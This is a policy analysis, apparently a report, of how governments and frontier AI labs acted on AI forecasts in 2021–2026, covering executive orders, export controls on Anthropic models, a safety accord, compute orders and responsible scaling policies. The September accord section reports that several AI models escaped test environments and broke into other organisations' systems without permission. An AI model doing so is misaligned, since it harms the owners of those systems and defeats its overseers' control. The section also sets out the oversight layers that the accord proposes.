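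By June 2026 he thought that time had come, mainly because Mythos Preview had shown that AI posed a serious threat to cybersecurity. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. He added that governments might need stricter rules if AI became as dangerous as nuclear material, perhaps quite soon, but he didn't want those rules yet.

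This change is consistent with the wait-or-act rule. As the risks became clearer, there was less to gain from another year of study, and a dangerous capability had become more likely to arrive within that year. But the evidence was much better for cyberattacks than for the other risks. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind, so much of the proposal still relied on a forecast.

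Going by his dates, he also seems to have waited too long. If Congress took three years to act, mandatory testing would begin in mid-2029, a year or two after he expected the "country of geniuses". He hoped that public concern would make legislators move faster than usual, and admitted that even the early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

Congress could have created a testing agency in 2024 and let it decide later which risks to test for. That would have saved time without requiring anyone to predict the dangers correctly. But it would also have given officials broad power over AI companies with few limits on its use. Amodei wants the law to name the four risks and guard against political favouritism.

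## What governments have done on the strength of the forecasts

Governments act on AI for many reasons besides forecasts, including accidents, lobbying and deadlines that somebody set years earlier. Comparing what an official document assumes about AI with the events just before it helps to separate these causes. The main American steps since 2021 look like this:

| Step | Expectation about AI | Deadline | What came before |
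|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | China could take the lead within a decade | Armed forces and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025 | China's AI plan of 2017 and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Recent trends show little sign of stopping | 90 or 180 days for many tasks | An order of October 2023 that called for it |
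| Congressional commission's call for an AGI programme, November 2024 | The first country to get AGI gains most | None | The commission's annual report fell due |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | AI will transform industry, science and culture | "Near-term" | An order of January 2025 that called for it, and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Executive order on frontier models, 2 June 2026 | The best models may be dangerous hackers | 30 days for a cybersecurity clearinghouse, 60 for a review system | Mythos Preview |
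| Export controls on two Anthropic models, 12 June 2026 | No forecast needed | Immediate | Doubts about a new model's safeguards |
| White House accord with six companies, September 2026 | Laws may eventually make sense | None | Models that broke into outside systems |

Until 2025 the documents made broad claims about where AI was going, and most were published on a schedule or because an earlier order required them. In 2026 officials reacted to particular models that had already done something alarming.

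### Broad expectations, 2021 to 2025

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to advise on policy. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they admitted that people still had much to learn about AI's power and limits but wanted big decisions at once. They quoted Henry Kissinger's version of the Collingridge dilemma, that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least. They proposed $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions.

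Their letter mentions the rapidly growing need for compute and data, but their main forecast was about China. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes the full report's warning that China could take the lead in the next decade "if current trends do not change". The commission's firmest deadline was for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The Pentagon seems to have missed it, since Pete Hegseth was still complaining about stranded data in January 2026. This fits Jeffrey Ding's view that armed forces adopt general-purpose technologies slowly.

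Of the documents in the table, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came closest to a scaling forecast. Biden attributed recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient chips, industry's growing willingness to invest and larger training datasets. He wrote that these drivers "show little sign of abating", though he added that nobody can predict technology with certainty. In the fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the White House was less guarded and expected significant effects on national security "in the near future".

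Biden issued the memorandum in October 2024 because his own executive order of October 2023 had called for it. The trends explain what he wanted done but not the timing, since he could have written much the same thing a year earlier. The delay mattered because the memorandum's 90-day tasks fell due on 22 January 2025, two days after he left office, and its 180-day tasks in April. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office.

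The memorandum's instructions on testing now look farsighted. Biden told the Commerce Department to build a lasting ability to test new models before release, if their developers agreed, for risks from hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems acting autonomously. Eighteen months later, Mythos Preview made hacking an urgent problem.

Less than a month after the memorandum, all 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, approved a report calling for a race to AGI. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Under the proposal, the government would sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies and give the project the military's top priority for supplies.

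The recommendation doesn't give a date for AGI, which makes it hard to judge. A new federal programme would barely have started if AGI is two years away, and there may be better ways to spend the money if it is 20 years away. The definition is also inconsistent, because it first describes AGI as at least as good as people in every area of thought, and then as better than "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher bar.

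The commission also found that the United States was ahead of China in AI models, total compute and advanced chips. It wanted the United States to race because it thought being first would bring lasting benefits. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, made the same argument in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), calling it critical for the United States to be "the first mover".

### How the race outlived the forecast

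The Trump administration kept the idea of an AI race but largely stopped describing it as a race to AGI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, all at once. It also argues that AI is too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage", a phrase that is hard to reconcile with the view that the decisive moment is only two or three years away.

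The plan described the main bottleneck as slow adoption, especially by large organisations and in fields such as healthcare, and not necessarily the supply of models. Another White House order that month, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, aimed to get other countries to adopt American AI.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* explains how the Trump administration's thinking differed from the Biden administration's. Some of Biden's senior advisers believed that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate, so they tried to keep chips from China. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was close. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called it a harmful distraction and "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's main adviser on AI, thought the United States would win if the whole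 world used American technology, in which case selling chips abroad would help.

The Biden and Trump administrations used the same word for different contests. Biden's officials mainly feared losing the lead in frontier AI, while Trump's feared losing customers. The fear of losing customers doesn't depend much on when transformative AI arrives. The rhetoric stayed almost as urgent after officials stopped believing the forecast behind it, so the forecast was probably not the only reason for the urgency.

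Officials used DeepSeek's R1 model to justify a choice they had already made. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, so it can hardly have caused that decision. Sacks said R1 proved Trump right because it showed how competitive the race was. He also argued that Biden's order had slowed American companies, which R1 doesn't show.

### Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

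In April 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at hacking. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), it caused concern in Washington and Brussels. By May the White House had drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to their strongest models.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it. He was concerned that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) notes reports that Sacks, who had by then left his post, and other technology leaders called the president before he changed his mind.

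Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, the main change was that the government would have 30 days with a model instead of 90. BGR's Sean Cooksey called this "a minor win" for the industry and thought the rest of the order was substantially the same.

The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes how the system is supposed to work. Agencies develop secret tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model counts. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose trusted partners, who get the model before the public does. The order explicitly doesn't authorise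 a compulsory licence.

Agencies had 60 days, until the start of August, to set this up, as Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported. According to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a clearinghouse for AI-assisted work on software vulnerabilities was due by 2 July and would coordinate scans, check the results and manage the distribution of fixes to hospitals, banks and utilities.

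The White House was uneasy about its own executive order on AI. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by attributing America's lead partly to the country's refusal to regulate heavily. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* calls the order the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance so far, but quotes a White House statement denying that the government was overseeing AI models at all.

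### Ten days later

Cooksey had noted that companies still feared the voluntary system would become compulsory, and events soon gave them more reason to. Anthropic publicly released a new model, Fable 5, on 9 June. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that people might be able to get round its safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

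Senior officials, including the treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff, met on the morning of 12 June. The government spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, then imposed export controls on it and a related model, Mythos 5. Hendrix (2026) writes in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the directive was about foreign use. But Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, DiMolfetta (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

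Before the models returned on 1 July, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating companies could also share their models with foreign governments.

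This episode is the best available test of whether forecasts or demonstrations move governments. Trump's officials had heard many warnings about future AI since January 2025, and several of them did not believe the most dramatic ones. But they drafted a review system within about a month of seeing Mythos Preview. The model was the most obvious change, since the president, many of his advisers and their dislike of regulation were the same as before.

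Another possible explanation for what happened on 12 June is political. Adam Thierer, a researcher who generally opposes AI regulation, says in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". Politics may well have made officials less patient with the company. But it explains the order of 2 June less well, because that order applied to every developer, and it doesn't explain why officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Jassy's warning is also hard to dismiss as an attack on Anthropic, since Amazon had invested in the company and stood to lose money if it did badly.

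Thierer's worry about favouritism is reasonable even if he is wrong about the motive. The government had no published standard for how good a model's safeguards must be, so nobody outside it could tell whether it had treated Anthropic fairly. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Hendrix sees the episode as further evidence that companies and officials need a more stable system of rules.

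Governments that act only on demonstrations also lose time. Fable 5 came out more than seven weeks before the review system was due. If agencies had begun work on the system when Biden's memorandum listed hacking as a danger, they might have had an agreed test ready, and officials would have relied less on a phone call from an investor. The earlier forecast still had a lasting effect, because the Commerce Department's testing centre survived the change of president under a new name. Forecasts helped to build some of the capacity to test models, but officials wanted much more of it only after a demonstration.

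### The September accord

Over the following months, several companies disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI reported similar incidents.

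Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
- A separate internal team that checks whether those controls work.
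- An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Companies must also try to keep their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as the government's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

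The accord's name doesn't necessarily mean that the White House was preparing for AI far beyond human ability. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term now also covers ordinary software such as tools that summarise emails. Officials may need another term for the systems that Bostrom and others warn about.

In both June and September, the government focused on something that had just happened. The June order was mainly about hacking because Mythos Preview could hack. The September accord tells companies to stop their models from breaking into other people's systems because several models had just done so. It also mentions biological and chemical threats, for which there had been no comparable incident, so forecasts still had some influence on it.

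The government responded more strongly to a doubtful safeguard on one model, which led to export controls within days, than to a series of actual break-ins, which led to a voluntary agreement. This may be because it already had the legal power to control exports, whereas compulsory testing would probably require an act of Congress. Industry pressure may also have contributed, since technology leaders had persuaded Trump to reconsider the June order. A government that waits for a demonstration of danger can therefore still end up with a weak policy.

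### China bets on adoption

China's AI strategy makes sense even without a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Its State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American officials. But the "AI Plus" plan, which sets no target for AGI, is mainly meant to strengthen the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population, according to Transformer.

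China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 goes a little further by promising to explore ways to develop general AI, but it doesn't commit the government to scaling or any other method. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which sounds much less like a specific endpoint.

The Chinese government's actions so far match what it has said. A state that wanted to reach AGI by scaling would probably gather its scarce chips into one project, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, but Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that scaling language models is enough. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, thinks general intelligence requires a body that can act in the physical world.

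China's government may also be adapting to its labs' limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says that betting everything on scaling would not make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer chips and less money than their American rivals. Ng adds that focusing on adoption suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data.

American rhetoric can influence that choice. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line about dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's account, but it describes the feedback that worries critics of racing.

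In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Yet within days the Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

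### Europe and Britain

European governments fear depending on American companies as well as falling behind. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reports that the European Commission redirected its network of scientific supercomputers towards training large AI models. The Commission then announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with 100,000 AI chips each, intended to train models with hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections. In February 2025 President Macron announced about €110 billion of investment pledges for AI in France.

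These plans assume that bigger models will be better, but they don't seem to allow for how fast leading training runs are growing. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a gigafactory that was the right size for a leading run in 2025 would, with the same chips, have a fifth of the compute needed in 2026 and a twenty-fifth in 2027. New chips would help, but Europe would have to keep buying them, mostly from an American company. A gigafactory could still be valuable for running models or training smaller ones, and those are better reasons to build it if the main aim is independence.

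Events in June 2026 showed how hard independence is for Europe to achieve. On 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Eleven days later the US government stopped foreign use of Anthropic's two newer models. A European hospital or bank that had started to rely on Fable 5 would have lost it for more than two weeks because of a decision in which Europe had no say.

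Britain has put some of its effort into testing. Its AI Security Institute worked with American testers to evaluate Kimi K3, the Chinese model that did badly at hacking. Skilled testers are useful whether transformative AI is two or 20 years away, so testing is among the measures that depend least on a forecast.

### Who promoted the race, and who gained

Companies began telling the American government about a race with China long before most officials had heard of scaling laws. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

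Other companies have also cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate them. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. An earlier AI Now Institute study recounts this and a similar episode from 2021, when 12 former security officials signed a letter warning that competition laws under consideration in Congress could harm America in its technology race with China. Reporters found that all 12 had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to big technology companies. China, meanwhile, was getting tougher on its own technology giants, including Alibaba and Tencent.

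The argument has also helped people win government contracts and attract investment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI, which had both warned about China, won government contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar building programme to beat China, then started an investment fund that buys into energy, chip and data centre companies. The fund's size is over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

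In its 2025 suggestions to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. A race with China may be a good reason to build power stations quickly, but it is less directly connected to copyright, and OpenAI would want both the power stations and the looser rules even without a race.

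AI companies have different interests in the race, however, and each has a theory of it in which its own business helps the country win. Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales, so it argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. It has also promoted "sovereign AI", the idea that every country needs its own AI infrastructure, which would require many more Nvidia chips. Anthropic, which makes models rather than chips, wants stricter controls.

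Government advisers sometimes have similar conflicts of interest. Two members of the National Security Commission on AI abstained from voting on two chapters of its report because of perceived conflicts, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Jacob Helberg, who sat on the commission that recommended racing to AGI, also advised the chief executive of Palantir and later joined Trump's State Department.

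People who criticise or qualify the race argument have financial connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic that also funded two of the research organisations that influenced Biden's chip policy. Dismissing arguments because of financial connections would rule out the arguments of almost everyone who works on AI policy.

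Sacks had political reasons to call the race competitive in January 2025, but he was right, since Chinese models were only about seven months behind on average. Altman's claim about a secret Chinese project has much less support, because no outsider has yet shown that one exists. Officials can judge both claims better by looking at Chinese models and data centres than by looking at who made the claims.

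Commercial interest probably does more damage by affecting what officials hear. Few companies pay lobbyists to tell officials that a rival is less of a threat than it seems. The AI Action Plan partly addresses this by directing intelligence agencies to collect information about foreign frontier projects and to help the Pentagon compare AI adoption by American security agencies with adoption by those of competitors and adversaries. Officials who read those assessments will depend less on the companies' accounts. Voters won't benefit unless the government publishes at least some of the assessments.

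## How labs set spending, releases and safety commitments

Unlike governments, which can wait for an alarming model before they act, frontier labs have to order chips before they have the customers to pay for them. Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that building and reserving a data centre takes a year or two. A lab therefore has to decide how much compute it wants in 2028 before it knows how good its models will be or how many people will pay for them. It then has to earn enough to pay for that compute, which makes it harder to delay a release or keep a costly safety promise.

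### Buying too much or too little compute

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He said Google could find other uses for spare data centres. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought Meta would take a bigger risk if it assumed superintelligence was five years away and it turned out to be possible in three.

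Amodei worries more about buying too much compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match. Amodei said that if it did and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could stop the company from going bankrupt.

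An example with Amodei's simplified numbers shows how both views can be reasonable. Suppose a lab uses half of its compute for research and half to serve customers, and each dollar of compute that serves customers brings in three dollars. The lab has to pay for all the compute it orders, whether or not it needs it. Its yearly profit is then:

| What customers want to spend | Lab ordered $100 billion of compute | Lab ordered $200 billion of compute |
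|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | −$25 billion | −$125 billion |
| $150 billion | +$50 billion | −$50 billion |
| $300 billion | +$50 billion, and rivals may take the other $150 billion of business | +$100 billion |

If the three outcomes are equally likely, the smaller order earns $25 billion on average and the larger one loses $25 billion. If the lab is 80% sure of the highest demand and gives the other two outcomes 10% each, the larger order earns $62.5 billion on average and the smaller one earns $42.5 billion. But the larger order also carries a 10% chance of losing $125 billion. Google or Meta might survive that loss because they make large profits from advertising, but a younger company probably wouldn't.

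The faster a lab expects demand to grow, the more it can lose by misjudging when that demand will arrive. If demand grows fourfold a year, one year of growth separates the top and bottom rows of the table. At tenfold growth, a lab that expected $300 billion would take in $30 billion if demand arrived a year late.

Patel pressed Amodei on why Anthropic doesn't buy far more compute if it expects a "country of geniuses" so soon. Amodei gave roughly even odds that such AI would arrive within one to two years, or perhaps three. He was less sure about adoption, and thought that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or at most five. Patel replied that this caution about buying compute would also suit someone who thought AI was ten years away from creating trillions in value. Amodei rejected that timeline and expected revenue in the trillions before 2030.

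A lab's orders are therefore a poor guide to what its leaders think is most likely. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* quotes Amodei saying in December 2025 that Anthropic wanted to be confident "even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning a scenario worse than nine out of ten outcomes it could imagine. If Anthropic follows that rule, its orders reflect the demand it considers almost certain. Amodei suspects that some competitors are less careful and "have not written down the spreadsheet", though as a competitor he is not the best judge of that.

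### What Anthropic has ordered

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, which would compound to a little under fivefold a year. In February, Amodei had said that a lab that ordered enough compute for tenfold growth would go bankrupt if it grew fivefold.

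Anthropic had made the opposite mistake and ordered too little for 2026. It filled the gap with short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Anthropic blamed these contracts for most of its $567 million operating loss, but it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. The company's adjusted profit margin is a better measure of the damage because it leaves out such charges. It fell from 19% to 15%. This is some evidence for Amodei's view, because a lab can recover from a fall of four percentage points much more easily than from bankruptcy.

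Anthropic has since ordered on a much larger scale. In its 2 November filing for prospective investors, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

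These commitments are large even for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the next year's commitments. The commitments average about $106 billion a year through the end of 2030. Annualized revenue would reach that level in less than four months if it kept growing at the third quarter's pace. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would be about $163 billion short by the end of 2030, before paying for anything else. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit, and planned to raise about $64 billion more by selling shares. It could therefore keep paying for several bad years, which is consistent with Amodei's claim to have planned for them.

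Anthropic is vulnerable because it has committed to pay its suppliers much more than its customers have committed to pay it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whether or not it uses it, while many customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business.

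### How orders help the forecast come true

A forecast that compute will keep growing can lead companies to build it. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion in leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies own the buildings and chips and can borrow to pay for them because Anthropic has promised to rent them.

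The lenders also act on a forecast. In the Anthropic building programme that Epoch AI studied, they arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply. If they had waited for the revenue to rise, Anthropic would have had less compute to generate it.

Overestimating customer demand can speed up AI progress, as long as the lab can still pay its bills. Amodei explained to Patel that when demand is lower than expected, a lab loses money but has more compute left for research, so it trains stronger models. When demand is higher than expected, the lab makes more money but has less compute left for research. Research already takes most of Anthropic's compute. Kahn reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving customers.

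Orders for chips help to ensure that compute grows, but they can't make a larger model more capable or a customer more willing to pay, so they can make only part of the original argument come true. The arrangement could also break down quickly. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic could lose suppliers, investors and customers at the same time if these companies lost confidence in AI. They might also keep more of the chips for themselves if they became more confident.

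These contracts also make it more expensive to slow down later. If a government wanted to limit training in 2029, companies would already have promised years earlier to pay for the chips, and lenders would expect their money back. Someone who thinks a slowdown may be necessary has a reason to say so before labs sign the contracts.

### Releasing a model while rivals are close

If a lab expects a rival to match its new model in eight weeks, four more weeks of testing would use up half the time it has the best model on the market. If the rival were a year behind, the same four weeks would use up less than a tenth of that time. Patel suggested to Amodei that a lab that stopped training new models would keep its profits for about two months.

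Anthropic's third quarter shows how quickly rivals can affect a lab's income. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slower growth largely to a "rough patch" in which Anthropic's models were weaker than competitors', while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. The rough patch can't be the whole explanation, since no company grows by 144% a quarter for long, and price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Still, a lab whose customers can leave at any time has good reason to fear falling behind even briefly. Anthropic has been trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which might also make it easier to hold a model back for more testing.

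The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. The Decoder mentions later reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Some of the time saved may come from automated tests, which OpenAI now uses alongside slower human reviews.

Labs have also held models back. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was pausing development of some models while it worked on signs that they might not behave as intended. Siegler compares this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, except that the labs had no formal agreement.

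Siegler also mentions less flattering reasons the labs might have had for the delays, which are keeping out new competitors, controlling their spending before selling shares, and saving scarce compute. Outsiders can't easily rule these out. Still, the delays show that a close race doesn't always force a lab to release a model as soon as it can.

However, conditions in the summer of 2026 unusually favoured caution. Models had just broken into real computer systems, the White House was planning to vet new ones, and both leading labs had a reason to wait. A lab that saw a danger its rivals had not seen would find it harder to wait. In February, Amodei admitted that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

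### Why careful labs want to stay at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains why people who fear AI would start a company to build it, even though competition makes caution difficult. His answer is the "Race to the Top", in which a careful lab publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its good practices attract staff and customers, so its rivals copy them. The lab also publishes analyses of risk, which help the public and governments oversee the whole industry.

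Amodei writes that he encourages other companies to copy Anthropic's responsible practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of one, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

The argument requires a lab to be near the front, because few people copy a company that is far behind. Amodei acknowledges the drawback that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic makes the world safer only if its influence reduces the danger more than its competing increases it, and nobody has measured either effect.

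There is some evidence that one lab's safety policy influences those of other labs. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, although governments were also asking for such policies. But companies can just as easily copy a weaker policy, and GovAI worries that they will use Anthropic's later changes as an excuse to weaken their own.

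Organisations other than labs also have influence. Siegler notes that the heads of Amazon and Microsoft have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Yet a warning from Amazon's chief executive helped get Fable 5 withdrawn in June, and METR studied Anthropic's research from inside without building a frontier model. Investors and evaluators are less able than frontier labs to invent new ways to train safer models, but they can affect safety while speeding up the race less.

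Another difficulty is that a lab following this argument has no clear point at which to stop. Whenever it left the frontier, it would leave it to companies it considers less careful. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is hard to meet, since Anthropic might be making an accident more likely by competing even if safe AI is possible.

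The pressure to keep up with rivals is strongest for recursive self-improvement, which may also be the most dangerous kind of progress. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to achieve it, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Amodei wants legislation to impose "speed limits" on the same process. A company can consistently hold both positions, since it may want a law that binds everyone but be unwilling to stop alone. Until such a law exists, though, staying at the frontier requires a company to pursue the process that Amodei wants to limit.

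### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In general, this meant Anthropic would delay its own work if it couldn't make it safe, though Miles Brundage noted in 2025 that the company could already relax its safeguards if its competitors did.

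Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 to separate what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the version in force since July, it argues that if one lab paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

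Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It loosened a safety commitment early because of this forecast about its rivals.

It now makes three promises that depend on what competitors do. The last row below is a case that they leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
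| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless rival is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

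The missing case is close competition with a reckless opponent, which causes most of the danger in models of AI races. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this gives others no commitment to rely on.

The first promise may also rarely apply. It applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and competitors keep their best models secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

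A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if overall AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled suggests the company is close to meeting the second test, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether it has. A company will have to make this difficult judgement about its own models when classifying them as "highly capable" could oblige it to delay them.

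Anthropic may also now justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other labs' models already create. This is a good argument about some kinds of misuse. If four public models will help a criminal make a weapon, a fifth hardly makes the criminal more dangerous. But all five labs can truthfully make this argument, and if they all rely on it, none of them fixes its model.

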